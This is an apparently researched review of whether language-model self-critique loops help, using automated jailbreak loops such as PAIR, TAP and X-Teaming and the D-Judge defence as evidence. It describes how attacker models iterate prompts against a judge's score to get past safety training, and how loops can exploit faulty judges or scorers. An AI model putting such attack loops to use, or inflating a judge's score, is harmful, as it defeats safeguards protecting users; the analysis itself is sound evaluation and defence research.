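# What automated attacks reveal about the reliability of model self-critique loops

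## How a self-critique loop works and how automated attacks use one

In a self-critique loop, a language model produces an output, criticises it and revises it, once or repeatedly. Developers use such loops to make code run faster, improve dialogue and check answers in mathematics. The idea is intuitive because people rarely write their best version first, and spotting a mistake often seems easier than avoiding it. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models. The question is hard to settle partly because a loop can beat a single attempt for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the criticism, such as making more attempts.

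Automated attacks on language models use much the same loop. One model writes a prompt meant to get past another model's safety training, reads the reply and tries again. Researchers have removed or changed parts of these loops and measured the effect, so the attacks provide useful evidence about self-critique in general. This evidence is limited because an attacking model gets information that a model reviewing only its own answer does not have.

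### The parts of the loop

A generator writes the first attempt and usually the later ones too. A critic comments on each attempt. The comment is one kind of feedback signal, which is any information about an attempt that the loop uses to revise, select or stop. Other kinds include a score, a test result or another system's reply. A selection rule determines which attempts go forward and which one becomes the final output, and a stopping rule determines when the loop ends. One model can fill all the roles with a different prompt for each, or several models can share them. Some systems skip the written critique and return the answer to the model, which tries to improve it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this direct refinement in their survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

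Two designs from 2023 are the origin of the two main styles. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave every role to a single model. Write M for the model, x for the task, yₜ for draft number t and fₜ for the feedback on that draft. Leaving out the instructions for each step, the loop is:

fₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Each revision therefore draws on all earlier drafts and comments. The prompts contain worked examples that steer the model towards feedback that proposes a concrete change and points to the exact words or lines that need it. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback identifies this as the reason the program is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision uses.

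Self-Refine stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback includes a signal that the draft is good enough. It normally outputs the last draft, even if an earlier one was better. For tasks where quality has several aspects, the model also gives each aspect a numerical score, which helps it choose among drafts.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, also a language model, uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short lesson about what went wrong. The lesson goes into a memory, which usually holds at most three lessons, and the actor's prompt for the next trial includes that memory. The loop runs until the evaluator passes an attempt.

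The evaluator differs greatly between tasks. For household chores in a text-based game, one version is a hand-written rule that flags a run when the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result or takes more than thirty actions. Reflexion's headline result is in programming, where the model writes its own tests and the computer runs them. For a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compares each answer with the correct one between trials. This is oracle feedback, meaning that it uses the correct answer, which experimenters have but users seldom do.

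### With and without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the stricter term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model gets no outside information beyond the original question. The model must also decide for itself whether to keep its existing answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, run this kind of loop both with and without an explicit written critique between the answer and the revision.

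Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right answer to begin with. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which is clearly true for some tasks. Stav and colleagues give the example of logical formulas, where finding values that make a long formula true can take enormous work, while checking a proposed set of values is quick. But for many everyday questions, nobody has shown that checking is easier than answering, and a model that misunderstood the question while answering may well misunderstand it again while checking.

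Other loops use an external verifier, a check that does not rely on the model's own judgement, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Gains from these loops can be real and useful, but Stav and colleagues point out that they do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes, because the verifier may have found them.

Kamoi and colleagues classify experiments by what each can prove, which helps identify some less obvious problems. Suppose a system uses a search engine only when it revises its answer. The revision may be better, but the system could have searched at the start, so the comparison shows little about how well it can correct its best first answer. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in the wording of prompts. When the request for feedback spells out requirements that the original request left vague, the "correction" is the model's first attempt at the full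 task.

The survey also puts loops in which one model writes the first response and a different model criticises or revises it in a separate category. Results from such a loop can show that the whole arrangement works better than some other method, but not that a model improves its own initial answers. The same limit applies to the attack loop, because it also involves several models.

### The attack loop

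Developers train language models to refuse requests that would lead to outputs outside a safety policy. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training, and researchers write jailbreaks to test it. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the black-box version, in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can only adapt its prompts to the outputs it observes.

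Automating this takes three roles. The attacker, a language model, proposes a prompt. The target, the model under test, replies. A judge, which is another language model or a classifier, scores the reply for how far it meets the attacker's goal, often with reasons attached. The attacker then revises the prompt and the cycle repeats. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, a paper about a defence, write the revision step as

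Qⱼ₊₁ = U(Qⱼ, Aⱼ, sⱼ, rⱼ)

where Q is the prompt, A the target's reply, s the judge's score, r the judge's reasons and U the model that does the revising. The shape is the same as in Self-Refine: an old draft and some comments go in, a new draft comes out. What Self-Refine lacks is A, a reply from a separate system.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the method in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), repeatedly queries the target and refines a single candidate prompt. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2024), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended this to a branching tree of prompts. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), discards unpromising candidates before they reach the target. After the target replies, TAP keeps only a fixed number of top-scoring prompts for the next round, according to *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026).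 TAP therefore differs from PAIR mainly in how many prompts it generates and discards, so if it performs better, better criticism need not be the reason.

The attack uses the judge's score to guide revisions and rank candidates. In the scheme that Gong and colleagues formalise, a maximum score also ends the loop and counts as a successful attack. Researchers then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or requests that count as successes. This rate depends on the judge and on how many tries the attacker gets. If the same judge is also used to calculate the rate, its errors affect both the attack and its measured success.

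The attacker receives the target's reply and a judge model's score. The reply is direct evidence of what the target produced, while the score is a fallible judgment of that reply. According to the review of earlier work in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), style and formatting can sway a judge more than safety does. A test suite returns a pass or a fail, but a reply has to be interpreted, in an automated loop by another model, so the reply is not a full external verifier.

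This is not intrinsic self-correction, and the difference limits what follows from an attack experiment. If critique helps an attacker, then models can make use of criticism that rests on another system's actual behaviour. Whether a model would benefit from criticising its own essay or proof in isolation remains open. A negative result probably travels further. If critique adds nothing even with real replies to work from, it would be odd to expect more of it where there are none. (Only probably, because writing prompts and solving equations are different skills, and a model could be a poor critic of one and a good critic of the other.)

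### Four sources of gain and how to tell them apart

When a loop beats a single attempt, the gain can come from four places, and often from more than one at a time.

| Source of the gain | Control | Sign that this source is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Independent retries at equal cost | Fresh attempts recover some or all of the gain |
| Selection by a score | The same selection, without critique | Scoring and picking alone recover more than unselected retries do |
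| Informed revision | A swapped or distorted critique | The gain shrinks when the critique no longer fits the attempt |
| Judge exploitation | A held-out check | The judge's score rises and the held-out measure does not |

Making more attempts raises the chance of success even without critique. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5% and twenty attempts, that is about 64%. The right comparison for a loop is therefore a set of independent retries that use the same amount of compute but no information from earlier attempts.

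Whether two methods use the same resources depends on what is counted. One round of explicit critique takes three model calls (answer, critique, revision), so it should be compared with three fresh answers. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, a study of small models repairing faulty programs, İşcan (2026) gives each condition the same number of new programs to write, but acknowledges that the amount of text going into the model still differs. Queries are the sensible unit for an attacker who can query the target only a limited number of times. A developer paying for computing would count tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

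Sampling several fresh answers also requires a way to choose among them. In mathematics, a common one is self-consistency, a majority vote over the final answers. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a vote over five answers as its matched-compute baseline, to separate the benefit of the critic from the benefit of extra compute.

A loop that scores ten candidates and keeps the best will tend to improve even when every new candidate is a blind variation, provided the score is informative. A control that isolates the effect of the critique therefore keeps the scorer, the number of survivors and the stopping rule, but withholds the critique. In a tree search like TAP's, pruning continues as before, but the attacker writes new candidates without any comments on the old ones. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*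 (2026) uses a related control in a simpler pipeline, removing the critic and passing the draft straight to the reviser. The difference between the results with and without the critic measures what the critique adds to a second pass.

Selection and guidance are worth measuring separately because a verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) observes this in a study of loops that edit code for drawings. A verifier that wrongly accepts a bad output also ends the loop too early. Selection can also occur unnoticed in the stopping rule. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticise, the loop stops as soon as an answer key confirms the answer, so the key, rather than the critique, keeps right answers from being revised into wrong ones.

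Informed revision is improvement that depends on what the critique says, which is what most people mean when they say that a model learns from its mistakes. The obvious test is to replace the critique with an irrelevant one and see whether the improvement disappears. Madaan and colleagues ran an early version, comparing Self-Refine's specific feedback with a generic request to improve and with no feedback at all. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) adds mismatched feedback to the comparison, and records how much the output changes separately from whether it gets better, since a comment can make a model rewrite a lot without improving the result.

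Generic feedback is an imperfect substitute for real feedback because it usually looks different, and models react to a prompt's form as well as its content. Two studies address this by using placebo feedback. İşcan shows a model its failing program with bullet points that either give facts from running the program or contain no such facts. Both versions use the same program, instruction, template and number of bullets, though their length and vocabulary can differ.

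*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) matches the two conditions more closely. Its models write test inputs meant to expose bugs, and the real feedback lists which earlier input caught which faulty program. The placebo keeps the length of the history and the number of programs caught but shuffles which input caught which program. It still indicates roughly how well the model is doing, so any remaining difference between the conditions comes from the information about which inputs worked.

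In attack research, the closest equivalent to a placebo distorts the feedback. The defence that Gong and colleagues propose rewrites the target's replies so that the meaning stays the same but the attacker's judge gives a misleading score. This is a harsher test than a placebo, because misleading feedback may leave the attacker worse off than no feedback. A drop in attack success therefore shows that the attacker was following its feedback, but not that accurate feedback is better than none. The attacker also receives the rewritten reply, so the reply and the score change at once.

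Judge exploitation is a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in what the score is meant to measure. It requires no intent on the model's part. Any process that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep the judge's mistakes, if they happen to score high. The remedy is a held-out check, a measure of success to which the loop has no access and against which it cannot optimise. İşcan uses tests that never appear in the prompt. Liang and colleagues let one accepted program define the correct outputs while the loop selects its tests, then freeze the selection and bring in other accepted programs to audit it. They compute

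inflation = (gain according to the first program) − (gain after the audit)

and a positive figure is the part of the apparent gain that does not survive the audit. For an attack, the held-out check could be a human reader or a second judge that scores only the finished attempts. A second judge is weaker protection than it looks if it shares the first one's blind spots, and Liang and colleagues make a similar concession about their accepted programs, which may have defects in common.

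These controls make it possible to test the claim that a loop shows "genuine reasoning" about its mistakes. If the claim is true, the loop should beat both independent retries and critique-free selection with the same amount of compute, its advantage should shrink when someone swaps in a different critique, and the improvement should appear on a held-out check. These tests measure behaviour and don't show what happens inside the model. The controls are also needed together, because a single comparison can mislead. For example, an irrelevant critique can make results worse, so a real critique may look excellent beside it even when independent retries outperform both.

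## Revising compared with trying again from scratch

Ten turns of critique and revision are worthwhile only if they work better than ten fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. Fresh attempts are simpler because they can run in parallel and none has to include the history of the others.

### Predicting what retries would achieve

Researchers can often estimate the success of independent retries without running any. The first turn of a loop has no history, so it is already a fresh attempt. Running the loop on one prompt several times, with different random seeds, produces several of them. If M of N first turns succeed, M/N takes the place of p in the earlier formula, and the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent retries is

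1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

If 4 of 20 first turns succeed, each attempt from scratch fails about 80% of the time, and the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Five attempts should therefore succeed at least once about 67% of the time. A loop that reached 60% after five turns would have tripled its first-turn rate but still done worse than five attempts from scratch.

Papers sometimes leave out the comparison with trying again from scratch. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in a single turn, and attributes the difference to adaptation. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

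That 88% is probably too high, however, because the calculation treats every prompt as equally difficult. Suppose half of the prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do. The overall rate is 20%, as in the first example, but five retries now succeed on 92% of the first half (1 − 0.6⁵) and on none of the second. The average is 46%, not the 67% calculated from the overall rate. Researchers therefore need to apply the formula to each prompt separately and average the results. Otherwise, a loop that reached 55% would look worse than retrying when it was better.

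The spread of difficulty has a large effect in real data too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to a target many times under 49 settings that controlled how randomly the target chose its words. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The success rate within 49 tries rose much more, because randomness gave many requests that had almost no chance of success a small chance on each try, which adds up over many tries.

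The formula itself also tends to understate how often independent retries succeed. Twenty first turns give only a rough estimate of a prompt's true success rate, and the curve flattens as the rate rises, so an underestimate lowers the prediction more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Suppose the true rate is 5%. More than a third of the time, all 20 first turns will fail, and the formula will then predict that retries never work. Averaged over every possible outcome, its prediction for ten retries is 34%, while the true figure is 40%.

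Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use a version that avoids this. It gives the exact chance that T attempts, drawn at random from the N stored ones without replacement, include a success:

1 − C(N − M, T) / C(N, T)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 successes in 20 stored attempts and five tries, this formula gives 72% instead of 67%. Both formulas work only if the stored attempts differ from one another. The authors found that a hundred attempts in one of their own experiments were in effect one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the target's settings left any real room for variation.

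### Ten turns or ten first turns

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) includes an appendix that makes this comparison for an attack loop. The paper is mainly about classifiers that use little compute to detect attempts to misuse a model.

The team gave an attacker model up to ten turns on each of 100 queries and ran 20 seeds per query. Before each new turn, the attacker received its history, including whether each earlier attempt had got past the monitor and whether it had worked on the target, according to an automated rater. For each query, the team used the 20 first turns to predict the success of independent retries, then compared that prediction with the adaptive procedure's results on the same seeds.

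Repeating the first turn worked better than the adaptive procedure at every length above one turn. This remained true after the team used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the attacker's single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. The team dropped the extra turns for the main experiments.

The known biases in this comparison mostly favour the loop. The team used the simple formula, which tends to understate how often retries succeed. Counting turns also favours the loop, because later turns carry a longer history and so use more tokens than a first turn. The rater whose verdicts the attacker saw also helped decide what counted as a success, so the adaptive attacker could exploit the rater's mistakes in a way that an attacker on its first turn could not.

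The paper doesn't test why revision lost, but arithmetic narrows the possible explanations. On any given prompt, a loop can beat retries only if some of its later turns, after a string of failures, succeed more often than a fresh attempt would. A revision usually keeps much of the previous draft, so a bad first idea can spoil several turns in a row, while a fresh attempt might start from a better one.

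One variant reversed the result. When the attacker also received three random successful and failed attempts from other seeds, the adaptive procedure did better than trying again from scratch, but by a margin the paper calls negligible. Even that margin may overstate the benefit of revising, because if another seed has already succeeded on the same query, an attacker running all the seeds has already succeeded too.

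These experiments cover only one subject area, cyber misuse, and the feedback as described is fairly thin, mainly two yes-or-no verdicts per attempt. A detailed diagnosis might have helped more. Kramár and colleagues point out that the result doesn't contradict the original findings for PAIR, because the PAIR paper did not include this baseline.

### What early successes can prove

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about extra iterations, but on weaker evidence. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using open-weight models without safety training as attackers, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

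| Method | Feedback from the target | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes, over up to three levels | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Refinement of single prompts (PAIR) | Yes, over up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | None | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations of the text | None | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

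The rows count attempts differently. In the tree-search row, an attempt is an entire search on one request, while in the bottom row it is one of the six transformations applied to each request. The 80 confirmed successes for fixed transformations on Opus 4.8 could therefore cover as many as 1.0% of the requests, if each came from a different request, which is still far below the rate for tree search.

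Franco observes that successful searches tend to succeed early. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes from this that additional iterations help the attacker little.

It is unclear what these totals include. The results table has 393 confirmed tree-search successes for Fable 5 and 685 for Fable 5.1. Before the judges' check, the totals were about 656 and 730, calculated from the share that passed. The step counts match neither set, so only their general shape is safe to use.

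One step of the tree search also covers a whole level of the tree. Each prompt that the search expands can produce three variants, and up to four prompts survive to the next level. Success at the first step can therefore mean that any one of several prompts worked.

In a standard tree search, the attacker writes the first level before the target has replied to anything, so the roughly half of successes that come at that level don't depend on feedback. We can't tell from the counts whether feedback helped with the other half, because independent retries would also succeed mostly at the start. The easier requests would tend to succeed first, leaving fewer and harder ones for later tries.

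Suppose, for illustration, that 608 of the 7,826 requests have a 40% chance of success at every level and the rest have no chance. Without any learning, about 243 requests would succeed at the first level, 146 at the second and 88 at the third, for a total of 477. The actual first-step count on Fable 5 was 247. This is no evidence that feedback was useless, since two adjustable numbers can easily be made to match two counts, and the counts would look the same whether or not feedback helped. A better test would have run the first level three times on the same requests and compared the result with the full tree.

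The gap between persuasion and tree search on Fable 5 (0.42% and 5.02%) is also not clear evidence that adaptation helps, because tree search gets several tries at each request and persuasion gets one. If all requests were equally difficult, at least one of twelve independent persuasion attempts would succeed on 4.9% of them. Requests surely differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but the study has no repeated attempts to show how much lower.

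On Fable 5.1, the rates are 7.63% for persuasion and 8.75% for tree search. In the text, Franco at one point calls persuasion the most effective attack on this model, but the table shows a slightly higher rate for tree search. Several tries and feedback together gained only about one percentage point over a single rewrite. But the two methods produce different kinds of prompts, so the difference may not come only from the extra tries and feedback. The comparison between the two Fable models also calls for caution, because the attacker model and the model that scored the branches both changed between rounds of testing.

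### Counting what each attempt costs

Unequal numbers of tries have distorted other attack comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one was scored on a single reply at the end of its search. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

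Plain repetition also worked on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model. When each of 160 unmodified requests was sent 50 times with randomness set very high, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on this model in about 50 tries, though a different judge scored the results. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocuous, so repetition would probably succeed less often on harder ones.

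A fixed limit on tries can change which attack looks best. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks that work through a conversation, first with up to 50 interactions and then with at most ten and no restarts. The tighter limit lowered one attack's success rate by 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the target, and barely affected another's. Swapping individual components between attacks showed that how an attack wrote its prompts mattered most, and how it refined failed prompts mattered moderately. This is some evidence that revision helps, but the swaps compared refinement methods only with each other, not with simply trying again.

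Even with equal tries, some attempts cost much more than others. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a score that penalises extra calls to the target, on the grounds that each call is another chance for the defender to notice. A failed attack scores zero. A successful one scores

1 − c(K/K_max)²

where K is the number of calls after the first, K_max is the upper limit on such calls, and c sets the size of the penalty. They use c = 0.2, so a success that takes the full budget still earns 0.8.

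On three small open-weight models, 20 rounds of PAIR succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60% of requests before any penalty, compared with 16%, 25% and 61% for a single persuasive rewrite. The 19 extra rounds therefore gained almost nothing on two of the models. PAIR's penalised scores are exactly 0.8 times the original ones, which means that every success was penalised for all 20 rounds, regardless of when it occurred. The penalised scores therefore don't show how quickly the attack worked. The size of the penalty is also a choice, so the score is better for describing the resources an attack uses than for deciding whether revision helped.

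In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure computation directly, by counting the arithmetic operations that the attacker, target and judge perform. They plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request, and read off the computation needed to break half of them. In one comparison, they set PAIR against an attack that picks a ready-made template at random each time and ignores earlier attempts, which comes close to comparing revision with retries.

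Of the nine models tested with both attacks, PAIR was ahead on three after ten tries, the random templates were ahead on four, and they tied on two. Some of the gaps were very small. The templates succeeded on half of the requests with less computation on all nine models, partly because no attacker model had to write them. This is strong evidence that the templates were more efficient but weaker evidence about whether feedback helps, since the templates may have been better prompts than the attacker's.

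Drawing more replies and optimising the prompt less can also make an optimised attack more efficient. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to about a hundred.

### Where revision beats retries

The best evidence for revision in attacks comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker revising in sequence succeeded more often than independent attempts with the same number of queries to the target, and that its lead grew with more queries. This is the opposite of the Gemini result. The OpenAI attacker had much richer feedback, including a record of the target's behaviour and comments from judge models, which may explain the difference. But the attackers, targets and tasks also differed, so nobody can yet say that richer feedback was the reason. Critique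 quality does seem to matter in at least one other attack loop. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), giving the same reviser a better-informed critic raised success from 57.3% to 63.2%, but the study did not compare either version with independent retries.

Outside attack research, the closest parallel is a search in which a model writes programs, a scorer ranks them and the model edits the better ones. The scores come from running the programs, so they are often more reliable than a judge's opinion. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), each method could propose 64 control programs for mobile networks per run. Searches guided by scores kept improving throughout the run, whereas prompting for new programs gained little after the first few.

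A more dramatic result comes from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model designs what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. On two tasks, 30 independent designs had average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while the best designs from the search reached 97% and 76%. Even the best of the 30 fell far short, so the gap isn't only due to the unfairness of comparing an average with a best result. Each design got the same amount of training, but the two methods may not have tried the same number of designs, so some of the gap could come from extra attempts.

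Comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals can also be misleading. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of program search, covering three search methods on each of five tasks. Editing an existing program used about six times as many tokens as writing a fresh one, because the prompt had to include the program and some of its predecessors. With equal tokens, and excluding programs that exploited faulty scorers, search beat fresh sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and was very slightly behind in one more. These margins are lower bounds, since search was still improving at the largest budget that could be compared and fresh sampling had nearly levelled off.

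In the other three comparisons, search did better by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks how to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps producing gains. On the other four tasks, a fresh program was almost as good and much cheaper.

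Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found something similar when they gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat an elaborate search system on four of nine mathematical problems. A simpler sequential method matched or beat the search system on six. This method showed the model earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run successfully, regardless of score, and asked for new ones.

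On their version of the Heilbronn problem, the sequential method scored 0.0365, the elaborate system 0.0356 and independent sampling 0.0334 (higher is better). They ran the elaborate system only once per problem, so its exact rank is uncertain. Still, two separate studies found that building on earlier attempts helps with this problem, and in the second, the model did better this way than with fresh sampling, even without written critique or selection by score.

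## What happens to an attack when its feedback is altered

Extra attempts and selection can raise an attack's success rate, so a rising rate doesn't show that the attack uses its feedback. İşcan adds that a longer prompt or a new template can also improve a model's output. A stronger test keeps the loop running but changes the content of the feedback. If the results stay the same, the loop probably made little use of that content.

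Even in loops designed around feedback, improvement may not depend on the feedback being correct. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model answers questions, compares its answers with the correct ones and rewrites its own instructions. In some runs, the researchers swapped the correct answers for wrong ones. Across science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, they found no significant loss of accuracy on new questions. With 30 runs per condition, they had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a small one. They think the loop mostly taught the model general habits, such as reasoning step by step, which wrong answers don't undermine. Someone who saw only the improved scores could easily have attributed them to the feedback.

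### How D-Judge changes the signal

Attack loops differ widely in how they react to false feedback. The main evidence comes from D-Judge, a defence that Gong and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The attacks they studied hold a conversation with the target and can refine the message several times at each turn. As in the loop described earlier, an updater model rewrites the message each time, using the target's reply and the judge's score and reasons.

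The conversation moves on once the score for turn i beats the best score from any earlier turn:

sᵢ > max(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Otherwise, refinement continues until the budget for that turn runs out. A maximum score ends the whole attack.

D-Judge puts a small language model between the target and the attacker to rewrite every reply before the attacker or its judge sees it. The rewrites usually raise the judge's score, so the attacker appears to be making more progress than it is. A separate model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

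"The same meaning" slightly overstates the similarity, because the rewriter is told to keep every fact but remove warnings and hedging. The five-point scale in the main experiments accounts for precautions and endorsement, so a higher score is partly a correct response to the changed tone. Human readers checked a sample of 100 rewrites and found that 90% of those that had passed the automatic check contained the same amount of usable information as the original.

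### How much success the attacks lost

Gong and colleagues measured the result by scoring the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended. They did not use the judge's verdicts on rewritten replies, because a fooled judge would count failures as successes. On 159 harmful requests to GPT-4o, the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks fell from 58.3% to 8.6%.

All five attacks used the same score-based rules for moving on and retrying. According to the MT-JailBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues, three of them originally reacted to refusals and one to a measure of similarity, so those four may have relied on the judge's score more than their designers intended. The fifth, X-Teaming, already used scores in its original form, which makes it the fairest test. Its success rate fell from 73.0% to 17.0%. On four other targets, it lost between 65% and 87% of its successes.

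X-Teaming succeeded 17.0% of the time against the defence, whether or not the attacker warned its judge that replies might have been rewritten and asked for a stricter evaluation. With the warning but no defence, it succeeded 72.2% of the time.

These drops may partly reflect the undefended attack's ability to search for replies that its judge overrated. The defended attack searched using rewritten replies and was scored on the originals, which it never saw. If the final check shared the judge's weaknesses, some of the successes lost under the defense were scoring errors.

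### Stopping, choosing and advising

In these loops, the attacker uses feedback to decide when to stop, which attempt to build on, and what to change. Only the last use, advice, is close to what people usually mean by learning from criticism. The tests on X-Teaming with GPT-4o as the target affect different combinations of these uses.

| Change to the loop | Attack success | Uses affected |
|---|---|---|
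| Rewriting that raises scores | 73.0% → 17.0% | Stopping, choosing and advice |
| The same, with a warned judge | 72.2% → 17.0% | Stopping, choosing and advice |
| The same, without early stopping | 73.0% → 30.8% | Choosing and advice |
| Rewriting that lowers scores | 73.0% → 34.8% | Choosing and advice, and stopping if the attacker misses a success |
| Rewriting of the first reply only | Substantial fall | Stopping, choosing and advice, through one false signal |
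| Relaxed progress rule, with accurate scores | Falls as the rule loosens | Choosing, but with fewer attempts |

False reports of success can greatly reduce an attack's success rate by making it stop too soon, even when the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose an attacker makes up to ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, and stops at the first maximum score. With an accurate judge, it succeeds 89% of the time. If the judge also gives the maximum score to half of the failures, each attempt has a 20% chance of ending the attack with a real success and a 40% chance of ending it with a false one. The overall success rate drops to 33%.

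An earlier defence relied mainly on this effect. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a system that, when the target refuses, returns a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker stops. In tests by Gong and colleagues, it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 43.0%.

To measure how much of D-Judge's effect came from attacks stopping at a maximum score, one experiment let them continue. The success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, recovering about a quarter of the original loss. This may understate the role of stopping, because only the final reply counted, and an attack that continued past a real success could end on a worse reply.

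Most of the loss therefore remained, but bad advice may not have caused it. Once a turn has received the maximum score, no later turn can beat it, so the progress rule makes every later turn use its full refinement budget. The scores also no longer help the attacker tell better attempts from worse ones.

Rewriting replies to lower their scores rather than raise them gives similar evidence. False successes should be rare in this case, yet the attack succeeded only 34.8% of the time. It also took an average of 10.44 refinement steps instead of 7.56. Here too, the false scores affected both the choice of attempts and the advice, and they could hide a real success from the attacker.

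In another test, D-Judge rewrote only the first reply and left the later ones unaltered. Attack success still fell substantially, so an early error can evidently have lasting effects. This could happen in several ways. A false maximum score can end the attack immediately. A high score below the maximum is hard for later turns to beat, and it also misleads the attacker about what worked.

Gong and colleagues tested X-Teaming's progress rule without changing the scores. Normally, the attack keeps refining a message that fails to beat the best earlier score. They allowed a limited number of such turns to end without further refinement, and the attack succeeded less often as they raised the limit. They conclude that the attack depends on a reliable series of score improvements. But ending a turn early also removed its remaining attempts, which would reduce success even if the revisions were no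 better than random changes. Replacing the lost revisions with the same number of fresh messages would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Among the single-turn attacks, D-Judge reduced PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%. TAP uses scores to decide which branches survive, while PAIR has no branches to rank, yet both lost slightly more than half of their successes. This suggests that false rankings do little extra damage, but the evidence is weak because the two methods also differ in other ways.

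### Whether the attacker understands its feedback

None of these tests isolates the effect of advice. A test that did would change only the comments and replies that the updater reads, and would keep the scores accurate so that stopping and choosing worked normally.

The attacker sees both the rewritten reply and the false score, but results with different judges suggest that the score itself matters. In single-step tests on a four-point scale, the rewriter raised the score for 54% of replies with GPT-4o as the judge, 46% with Gemini-3-Flash and 45% with GPT-5.4. In full attacks with these judges, X-Teaming lost 88%, 58% and 47% of its successes respectively. The same rewriter produced the replies each time, so their wording alone probably doesn't explain the differences, but three judges are too few to establish a pattern.

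Even if the score explains most of the effect, an attacker's dependence on it does not show understanding. An attacker that ignored every comment and kept only what scored well would also fail when the scores were wrong.

The results from Melcer and colleagues are relevant to X-Teaming, which refines its messages with a method from the same family as theirs. In their main runs, the loop always adopted the new instructions and ran for a fixed number of rounds, so the feedback served only as advice, and making it wrong did little harm. Using wrong answers to select among candidate instructions lowered accuracy in one of the arithmetic comparisons, though they had only five runs per condition. A plausible reading of both studies is that false feedback does most of its damage when it is used to stop the loop or to choose between candidates. But the tasks are very different, and an attacker may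 need specific advice more than a model that is learning to format its answers does.

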